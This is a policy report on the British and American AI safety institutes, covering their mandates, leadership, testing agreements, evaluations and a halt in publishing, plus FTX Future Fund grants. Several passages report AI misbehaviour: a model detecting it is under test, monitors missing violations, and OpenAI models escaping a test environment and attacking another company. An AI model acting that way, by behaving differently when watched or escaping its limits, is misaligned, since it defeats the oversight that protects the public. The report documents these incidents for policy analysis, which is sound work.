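According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. The first occasion may have had nothing to do with the White House. So the institute's access to models depends on both the companies' willingness to share them and the American government's permission, and either can be withdrawn without any change in British policy. If Kyle did choose the word "security" to please Washington, it gave the institute little protection once American officials had their own security concerns.

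Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should prepare for more of this by relying less on early access. It could help British firms that test AI products become trusted suppliers, partly by setting testing requirements for systems used in power grids and hospitals. It could also study how one country might verify what another is doing with AI, or how to trace an AI agent's actions back to its owner. Much of this would be worth doing anyway, but none of it would let the government find out, before release, what the next model can do, which was the main reason for creating the institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that only legislation could replace goodwill with a right of access.

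### The letter of 29 November 2026

The clearest evidence about the institute's priorities is a letter from its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, to Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister in July. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned mainly about loss of control, which Kyle had left off his list of main risks.

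They were concerned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter on 30 November, explains that better AI can do more of the research that produces still better AI. If this process ever ran without people, it would be recursive self-improvement. Progress could then outpace efforts to measure what new systems can do and to develop safeguards for them. The institute also acknowledges that progress could slow, and notes that people still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

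De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. According to Self (2026), in *Burnham*, they found "no reliable evidence" that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems. They added that clear proof of a sharp acceleration might arrive only once it had begun, which means that the institute's tests may not give warning in time.

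A German blog post, ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), summarizes the evidence in the letter. The post is unsigned and mixes summary with opinion, so its figures need some caution. It reports that:

- Anthropic's models led 26% of the company's research and development, with people only supervising, compared with less than 1% in February.
- About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on Anthropic's internal platform. An automated monitor had flagged about 100,000 records of their work, and people looked at around 50 of those.
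- In the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognized 85% of the time that it was in a test, even though the testers had tried to disguise the fact.
- When GPT-6.2 Astra had to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known violations. When it could also read the other model's written reasoning, it missed 51%.

The third figure is the most troubling for the institute. A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, so a good result proves little. According to the blog post, the companies also use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester sees them. If so, pre-deployment testing starts too late to catch dangers that arise while a company is using a model to build its successor.

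### What Burnham did with it

Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter and quoted it the same day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior members of Parliament who question the prime minister. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, the day before the letter was dated, and had also been talking to the institute. The letter probably set down advice he had already heard.

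He told the committee that the world was near a "dangerous tipping point" and announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

1. People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
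3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute's task is to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, and to the companies for independent tests of their models.

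Burnham gave the institute a bigger role in diplomacy, and perhaps more money, but no new right to see a model, so for now companies can still decline to show it one. The third part of his compact would come closest to creating that right if governments wrote it into law, and Narayan had promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Burnham acknowledged the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. After the events of September, Britain can't count on American support.

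### How it outlasted two prime ministers

No law prevented the government from closing the institute. Kyle renamed it with an announcement, and Burnham's government moved it with a sentence in a press release. Either could have closed it almost as easily. Proposals to put the institute into law have so far failed.

The institute most likely survived because each prime minister found a use for it. Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety and needed a concrete result from his summit. Starmer's government wanted growth and presented the institute as necessary for it. Burnham needed expert backing for his G20 plan, and the institute could supply it within months of his taking office. The renaming probably helped with the first handover, because it let a new government treat its predecessor's project as its own. As part of that change, the institute gave up its work on bias.

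The people running AI policy also stayed in or near government. Hogarth chaired the taskforce under Sunak and still chaired the institute under Starmer. De Zoete had been Sunak's adviser on AI. Ollie Ilott, an early director of the institute, now leads the AI Taskforce, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). A new minister who asked officials for advice on AI would often have been talking to someone who had helped build the institute. FHI, by contrast, had few supporters in the faculty that decided its future.

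The institute was also lucky that AI became much more capable and started causing serious incidents while the institute was still young. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since July. If progress had stalled in 2024, a government looking for savings might well have questioned the need for 100 people to test chatbots. The institute has not yet faced a prime minister who thinks its work is unnecessary.

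### The international network

Other governments copied the British model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organizations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and several of these organizations had British help. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link the institutes in an International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as its first chair.

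In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British institute took over as coordinator. The new name describes the members' work but not its purpose, which suits a group whose two founding institutes had both dropped "Safety" from their own names earlier that year.

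Some governments still use the word "safety". Australia and Canada each have an AI Safety Institute, and the British institute announced a closer partnership with the Australian one in May 2026. A month later, Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI "safety and security".

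## The US institute: three names, changing mandates and leaders

The American institute started in the same week as the British one but has faced more political difficulty. President Biden, who founded it, left office 14 months later, and his successor, Donald Trump, had campaigned on repealing the executive order behind it.

### The founding order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. An executive order is a president's instruction that binds federal agencies without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. Biden's order required NIST to write guidelines for AI developers, including some for red-teaming. It also required companies building the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government.

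The Commerce Department created the institute two days after the order, to carry out its share of the work. The institute's official mission was to "advance the science of AI safety". Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, had been an economic adviser to Biden and took up the post in February 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. A month later she said she wanted to reduce the risks of AI models, promote watermarks that distinguish synthetic from real content, and work with allied governments so that companies would face similar conditions abroad.

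### Why the repeal didn't close it

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Later that week he signed his own order, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The new order also set up a procedure for finding and undoing whatever agencies had already done in response to Biden's, according to MeriTalk's *White House Aims for AI Action Plan Within 6 Months*.

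The institute survived because it did not legally depend on Biden's executive order. It was an office inside NIST, which Congress created and funds. NIST's authority to work on AI standards comes from a law that took effect on 1 January 2021, in the last weeks of Trump's first term, and a president cannot repeal a law by executive order. The companies' duty to report their safety tests had no such protection and lapsed with Biden's order.

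But the 2021 law doesn't mention the institute. A Commerce secretary had created it, so a later secretary could close it, and the review of Biden-era actions gave the new officials an occasion to consider that. Kelly left in early February, about two weeks after the repeal. For the next four months the institute kept a name and mission that the new administration had not endorsed.

### What Lutnick changed in June 2025

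Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce secretary, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* quotes him complaining of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promising that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

This was an odd complaint to make about the institute, which had no power to regulate anyone. Its guidelines and tests were voluntary, and the one compulsory part of Biden's policy, the reporting duty, had ended in January. Lutnick therefore freed companies from very little, but he did change the center's purpose.

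| Subject | Institute under Biden | Center under Lutnick |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Advance the science of AI safety" | "Harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial AI |
| Testing of companies' models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Risks to examine | Risks of advanced AI in general | "Demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" |
| Synthetic content | Watermarking an early priority | Not mentioned |
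| Rivals' AI systems | Not a stated priority | Tests for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" |
| Relations with other governments | Cooperation with allies | Resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology |
| Standards | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines, and American "dominance" of international standards |

The testing program survived almost intact, which is why the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation could welcome the change. Its president, Brad Carson, wanted lawmakers to ensure the center had "sufficient resources and authority" (quoted in MacKenzie), but Lutnick's statement provided neither. Members of Congress have proposed writing the center into law.

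"Demonstrable" may be the most important new word. In June 2025 a tester could measure whether a model helped somebody make a chemical weapon. Nobody could similarly demonstrate that a model would escape its operators' control, so the center could decline to work on that risk without denying that it existed. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, so loss of control now seems to fit Lutnick's wording. In autumn 2026 NIST published the center's advice on preparing for incidents while a model is still being trained or evaluated.

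### The AI Action Plan and the drift towards adoption

In July 2025 the administration issued America's AI Action Plan, a list of "nearly a hundred Federal actions" according to White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The plan gave the center several tasks:

- Test the most capable American models for national security risks, together with the companies that make them.
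- Look for security flaws and hidden behaviour in the systems of rival countries, and track how those systems compare with American ones.
- Study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions or censor their answers.
- Help federal agencies to run their own evaluations, and hold at least two meetings a year where agencies and researchers can compare methods.
- Join a research program, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how AI models work internally and how people can control them.

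The first two repeat Lutnick's mandate. The last comes closest to the safety science of the Biden years, which is a little surprising in a plan whose stated goal was "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan also called on NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main guide to AI risks. Peter Kyle had similarly excluded bias from the British institute's work five months earlier.

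An action plan is a statement of policy that provides no money and creates no legal duty, so the center's tasks still depended on what officials chose to pursue. The Federation of American Scientists' paper *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* expressed doubt that any existing federal body had the flexibility, scale and technical depth for the Commerce Department's part of the agenda. It proposed a new national laboratory, with the center as one source of expertise.

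By March 2026 the center's own description of its work had changed further. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of briefing slides in which the center's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, appears, lists five "focus areas". The first is to support the "diffusion and adoption" of AI across the American economy. The others are to shape international conditions in favour of American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment, and protect American AI from adversaries. The list does not name pre-deployment testing, though it would fit under secure deployment.

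One slide is weak evidence, since officials simplify their work for a briefing. Still, Lutnick's mandate did not include spreading the use of AI within the US, and nine months later that task was first on the list, although the center's name had not changed.

Meanwhile the White House was giving related work to other agencies. In June 2026 Trump signed an order whose section on "Secure Frontier Model Deployment" assigned that work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA, the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software weaknesses, it did not name the center among the agencies developing it. Lutnick's mandate had put the center in charge of "unclassified evaluations" only, so it was likely to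 lose some of its role to the intelligence agencies once the government started treating the strongest models as a security matter.

### "Super intelligence"

The center got its third name because President Trump dislikes the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026) recalls in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* that Trump first complained about the word in public at the launch of the Action Plan in July 2025. He tried out "supreme intelligence" that December and polled his followers on social media in September 2026. On 22 September he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would say "super intelligence" from then on. A week later he signed the order that made this the policy across the executive branch, "to the maximum extent permitted by law".

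The order has little legal effect. Super intelligence (SI) means whatever American law already defines as AI, and the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). The center's existing contracts with AI companies should therefore not be affected. Trump also gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the one in the statute, which only Congress can change.

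It is unclear exactly when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST updated its other pages quickly. It last changed its general page, now called *Super intelligence* (2017), on the afternoon of 30 September 2026, the day after the order. By 8 November the Associated Press was using the center's new name and writing that the old one had applied "until recently", so the change most likely happened between those dates. The letters "AI" in the acronym now stand for "Advancing Innovation".

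The second name came with a new purpose, but the third did not change the mandate. On the center's page, NIST lists the same tasks that Lutnick set in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". NIST apparently left the rest of the text alone. The list still includes coordination with the "Department of Defense", although Trump's order of June 2026 refers to the head of that department as the Secretary of War.

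### Four known leaders, one of them for four days

| Period | Head | Reported reason for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 to February 2025 | Elizabeth Kelly, director | None given; she left soon after the change of president |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | Unclear | |
| April 2026, for four days | Collin Burns, director | The White House objected to his ties to Anthropic |
| April to July 2026 | Chris Fall, director | None given; the post was reportedly temporary |
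| Since July 2026 | Arvind Raman, acting director | Still acting in November |

Burns is very probably the researcher who led the weak-to-strong experiments at OpenAI. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) cites a report in The Hill that the White House forced Burns out because of his links to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration. The Associated Press reports that he was hired and then fired within days, but gives no reason.

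It is reasonable to object to putting someone from an AI company in charge of testing that company and its rivals. Ethics rules usually address this conflict of interest by keeping the official out of decisions about a former employer. If The Hill's account is right, the objection to Burns was about which company Burns had ties to, which is harder to defend. Most people with the technical knowledge for the job have worked for one of a few companies, and any of those companies may fall out with a president.

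Fall replaced Burns and stayed three months. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his resignation on 20 July without explaining it. PYMNTS also relays a report that the job was always meant to be temporary, which would make his departure less dramatic. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) and the Associated Press both treated it as the loss of a permanent head. If the job was temporary, the administration chose a permanent director only once in 2026, and removed him within the week.

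Raman was already the full-time director of NIST when he took over the center. By then the center also lacked an obvious political patron. David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had stepped down from that role in March, and nobody had replaced him by July. The center had no insiders like those who could speak for the British institute when ministers changed.

### Reporting to the White House

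Two former government officials told the Associated Press that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), does not say which office made the request. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force. This is probably the task force that, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026), adopted its charter in mid-October.

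Critics fear for the center's independence because officials close to the president could soften or suppress results that embarrass the AI industry. The center's findings bear on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such jobs. The worry is greater because the center had already stopped publishing its assessments of models, and Congress had started asking why in August.

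Others see an opportunity, because an office with $10 million a year and no permanent director has little influence in Washington, and direct access to the White House could bring it attention and perhaps money. In September Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. The center would be a natural choice for that work because it already tests models.

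That job would also expose the center to the pressure the critics describe. If it found that a company had broken the pact, it would be reporting bad news about the president's policy to the president's staff, who would have a reason to keep the finding quiet.

The center was never very independent, though. No law protects its director or its findings, although the Associated Press calls it an independent division of the Commerce Department. If The Hill's report is right, the White House was already able to remove a director in April, well before it asked for informal reports. The new arrangement may therefore reduce the center's freedom less than the critics think.

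The informality is a better reason for concern. Britain also moved its institute close to the head of government, but it announced the move publicly, and the responsible minister is publicly known. The US institute still formally reports through Raman to Lutnick. If a finding changes before publication, outsiders will have trouble learning whether NIST scientists or someone at the White House changed it.

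## What carried over from the US AI Safety Institute: staff, agreements and capacity

At the end of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute was just over a year old. It had a budget of about $10 million a year, testing agreements with two AI companies, a consortium of outside members and a new taskforce of federal agencies. Now under its third name, CAISSI, it still has all of these, and has agreements with more companies. But it no longer publishes its findings from tests of American models.

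| | End of 2024 | Late 2026 | Signs of use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | About $10 million a year | About $10 million a year | Tests and guidance still appear |
| Staff | Headcount unclear | Six small teams, none hiring in September; headcount unclear | Same as above |
| Agreements with AI developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | Earlier agreements renegotiated; Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added | Tests of American models with safeguards switched off |
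| Consortium | More than 280 members | New name, wider goals, six task groups | Recruiting members |
| TRAINS taskforce | Commerce and four other departments | More than ten agencies | Little public evidence |
| Joint tests with Britain | Two American models, before release | One Chinese model, after release | Results published in July |
| Published tests of Chinese models | None | At least five reports since 2025 | Several since June |

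### Staff and money

The center's size is hard to establish. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes six small teams but gives no headcount, and the Associated Press story on ABC News just calls it "tiny". Two teams, Cyber and Chem/Bio, test whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. Agent Security looks for ways to hijack AI agents. Frontier Assessment compares American and foreign models and works with companies on pre-release tests. Applied Systems studies how AI performs in real workplaces, and Partnerships manages the agreements and helps write voluntary standards.

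None of the six teams was hiring when NIST last updated the page, on 30 September 2026. The only opening left was the Applied Systems team's research fellowship, which takes applications twice a year. A year earlier, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* had offered federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits.

The Associated Press reported departures from the center, which make its pause in hiring more harmful. FHI's decline at Oxford began the same way. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior people to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.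 This is probably the informal arrangement that former officials described to the Associated Press in November. If the three continue to run the center from the White House, it will keep their skills but be less independent of the president's staff.

Little is certain about which staff remain from 2024. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) reports that the institute expanded its leadership team that April. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and founded the Alignment Research Center, became head of AI safety. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, later went to Anthropic, and the chief technology officer, Elham Tabassi, went to the Brookings Institution, a think tank. NIST's description of the present teams doesn't name their leaders, so it doesn't show whether Christiano or the people he recruited are still there.

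It is also unclear how many staff the institute lost in the cuts of early 2025. That February, American news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 employees who were still on probation. Nearly everyone at the institute was a recent recruit, and recent recruits are the easiest federal employees to dismiss.

The budget has hardly changed. EA Crux Project lists the institute's initial budget as $10 million, and the Associated Press reported the same figure in November 2026, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, $10 million would cover 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. The work has grown, however. By NIST's count, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center 17 tasks, which leaves less than $600,000 for each. OpenAI and others have asked policymakers to give the center more money.

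### The agreements with AI companies

The institute signed its first two testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce the models' risks. Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, said the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment", according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024).

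By the end of the year, the American and British institutes had used the agreements to jointly test a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They had also published how the models did on tasks in biology, hacking and software development.

The center renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's priorities, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allow testing before and after release, as well as research. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* connects these agreements to national security. The center's formal access to American models is therefore wider than the institute's ever was.

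The same month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website that described the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Removing the description doesn't cancel the agreements, and NIST still wrote in September that leading companies were working with the center on tests before release. But outsiders now have less information, and unless they can read the renegotiated terms, they cannot tell how long before launch the center gets a model or whether the terms limit which risks it may study.

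A comparison from July 2026 is better evidence that the access is real. The center and the British institute compared a Chinese model, Kimi K3, with the leading American ones. They tested the closed American models with some safeguards switched off, to see the most the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot switch off these safeguards, so at least one of the two institutes must have had special access. The comparison doesn't show that this access began before the models were released.

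In September, the White House asked companies to hold back new models from the British institute. That request also makes little sense unless the companies were showing unreleased models to some part of the American government. The agency involved may not have been the center, since Trump's June order had given much of this work to other agencies.

The center has also made agreements with partners that don't build leading models. NIST lists a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government. Under the memorandum, the center helps evaluate AI systems that agencies are considering buying, which fits its move towards promoting AI adoption.

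### The consortium

The AI Safety Institute Consortium let companies, universities and nonprofits work with NIST on guidelines and measurement methods. EA Crux Project puts the consortium's membership at more than 280, including the major AI laboratories.

NIST changed what it expected of the consortium's members well before it renamed the consortium. In March 2025, Wired reported that a new version of the members' agreement had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills members were expected to bring, and that NIST wanted them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" instead. The word "Safety" stayed in the consortium's name for another 14 months.

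The NIST AI Consortium, which took that name in May 2026, has six task groups. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) describes work on ways to evaluate AI systems, on AI in scientific research and on promoting American technology. One group is working on an early draft of a standard for testing AI, and another deals with how people label data about risks. Members who joined in 2024 to improve measurement could probably continue much the same work, but those who joined to work on fairness or labelling synthetic content have less reason to stay.

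NIST has invited new organizations to send letters of interest. It is unclear how many of the original members are still active, and in a group this large, a membership list would be little help in identifying who does the work.

### The Scale agreement, from signing to DualChem

One agreement, with Scale AI, can be traced from beginning to end. Scale AI, whose work includes building tests for AI systems, began talking to the AI Safety Institute soon after the institute was created. In February 2025 the two announced a CRADA, the standard contract for joint research with a federal laboratory.

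Scale had people who could write good tests, and the government knew more about the dangers. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. That turned out to be a much safer choice than a project on biased hiring software would have been, because chemical weapons were among the three "demonstrable risks" that Lutnick named when he changed the institute's mandate in June 2025.

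The result, DualChem, came out on 28 October 2026, after 20 months and two name changes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as a set of 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the answers could help either a legitimate chemist or a dangerous one. Earlier tests had mostly used plainly harmful requests, which a model can learn to refuse without being able to assess risk well. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

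Scale tried about 30 leading models on the test. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. The models often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was. Even when they recognized that an answer could be misused, they usually gave it. The researchers found no tendency for models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, although they had expected one.

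These results are worrying, but they are indirect evidence about weapons. A beginner who gets a correct answer to a chemistry question may still be unable to use it in a laboratory. Testing whether they can requires an uplift study, and NIST is taking comments on its draft guidance for such studies until 22 February 2027.

Scale has kept the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them. Max Fenkell, the company's head of policy, called DualChem another tool for the government to assess risk and said Scale could repeat the exercise in other fields. It is unknown whether officials have used it to make a decision about any model. The contract continued through both renamings and produced something the government can use. A private partner announced the results, at a time when the center itself was publishing little about American models.

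### The TRAINS taskforce

In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce, because some of the knowledge needed to test AI models is secret. For example, testing whether a chatbot could help someone build a nuclear weapon requires knowing which details matter, and in the United States the people who know that work largely for the Department of Energy.

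According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce's first members included the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, ten Energy Department national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned to share expertise and equipment, develop tests and try to break models together. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

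The interagency group may be the most valuable thing the center inherited, because it gives a small office access to laboratories it could never afford. It could also make the center easier to replace. The NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, both founding members of the group, now have their own roles in securing the strongest models, and they may need the center's testers less after having worked with them.

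For now, the agencies still work together publicly. In October 2026 the center, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) covers preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. It defines a "control incident" as one where an agent, without instructions from its operator or an attacker, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set. The term describes loss of control, which was not on Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks.

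The number of agencies in TRAINS doesn't measure how much testing it does. A taskforce can add members and hold meetings without testing a model, and if it does test one, the results are likely to stay secret.

### Testing Chinese models

The center's clearest public output is a series of reports on Chinese models. Most of these models are open-weight (free to download), so the reports are evidence of the center's technical skill but not of any special access to models.

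The first covered DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap models had alarmed American investors in early 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center ran three DeepSeek models through 19 benchmarks and concluded that they trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In a statement NIST published, Lutnick used the report to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

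The center's later reports make it less likely that it was producing results to order, because they include findings favorable to a Chinese model. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models. Two months later it found a much smaller gap for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The center also thought GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking better than other Chinese open-weight models it had tested.

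To make these comparisons, the center combines results from many tests into one score. The method borrows from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of successes and failures. On the center's scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten:

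odds for model A ÷ odds for model B = 10^((score A − score B) ÷ 400)

If a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task, a model 400 points ahead has about a 91% chance (odds of ten to one), and one 200 points ahead has a 76% chance (about 3.2 to one). The center can express a Chinese model's gap in months by looking up when the leading American models reached its current score.

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July, so the two institutes had little time. They published their results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

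In one part of the test, models had to build a working attack for each of 41 security flaws in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, which is the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other part was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached between steps 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models completed it in six and seven of ten. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack unless its security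 was very poor.

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes acknowledged the limits of their one-week test. They could run only some of their usual tests on the model, and they based its overall score on the browser flaws alone, so that score is less certain than the others.

The joint test shows that the partnership with Britain was still working in the summer of 2026, after both institutes had changed their names. But their published work has shifted since 2024, when they examined American models before release and made their findings public. In the 2026 test, American models appeared only for comparison.

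### The halt in publishing

In early June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026) relayed the story on 10 June in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*. According to Gizmodo, which also drew on the Journal, Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. The center was expected to keep testing models internally and share its findings with other agencies.

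Cairncross's role is surprising because he does not work for the Commerce Department, but The Information's report in October helps explain it. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier, around April, to help manage the center. If so, the White House was involved in running the center before the halt, and well before anyone proposed moving its officials.

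It is reasonable to withhold certain details of test results, or to delay publishing them for some months. A detailed report on which models are best at breaking into networks would help criminals, and a weakness should stay private until the company has fixed it. The British institute also keeps some of its results confidential. But these concerns don't justify telling the public nothing about how an American model performed.

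Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June, although the Associated Press dates Congress's questions to August. Budd (2026) asked about the reported instruction and pointed to Trump's June order. In a statement published by Senator Budd's office (2026), he said he wanted the center's research published where possible so that developers of models and tests could learn from it.

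In the August letter, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, asked Lutnick to explain, by 1 September, the removal of the center's leaders, the disappearance of the page about testing agreements, and the block on assessment reports (Khanna, 2026). He also complained that the center no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models. The Action Plan had directed the center to study these and to publish "as appropriate", which gives officials wide discretion. The summary of the GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, since it covers capability, safeguards and security but not censorship (CAISI, 2026).

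The center still publishes some of its research, so the Associated Press exaggerated in November when it said that publication had stopped. The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out after the June order, and NIST also lists one on GLM-5.3, a model released in August. Guidance for companies has continued too. Either the order applied only to American models from the start, or officials have since made exceptions for Chinese ones. In both cases, the US government now tells the public more about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of the American models that most Americans use.

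This was partly true before June. NIST's list of the center's work appears to include no separate assessment of an American model after the joint tests of late 2024. The order therefore formalized a gap in published assessments that had already lasted about 18 months, and it ended the chance that the five developer agreements would lead to public reports.

Outsiders can no longer learn from the center which unreleased models it has tested, how long it had to test them, what it found or whether the company fixed the problems. Companies may describe these tests in their launch reports, but they choose what to include. Private testing can still do a lot of good, since a company can fix a flaw without disclosing it. But if the center's testers lost their access or stopped looking for certain dangers, the public would have no reliable way to notice.

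## When the funder fails: the FTX Future Fund and reliance on one donor

A safety institution can also fail because its funder does, even if nobody at its host wants it closed. When a funder fails, many institutions can lose their funding at once. This happened in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable fund could no longer pay the grants it had promised.

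### Nine months of grants

The FTX Future Fund opened in late February 2022 to improve humanity's long-term prospects, using money from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies. It planned to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps up to $1 billion, according to The Block's *FTX Foundation's Future Fund team resigns, condemns exchange's behavior*. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Of these, 76 were for AI, worth about $20 million, or 15% of the money.

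The fund worked unusually fast. It gave the public three weeks to apply, received more than 1,700 applications and funded 69. It also gave over 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars each. When a regrantor proposed a grant, the staff checked it mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and usually decided within 72 hours. Regrantors chose more than half of the AI grants by value.

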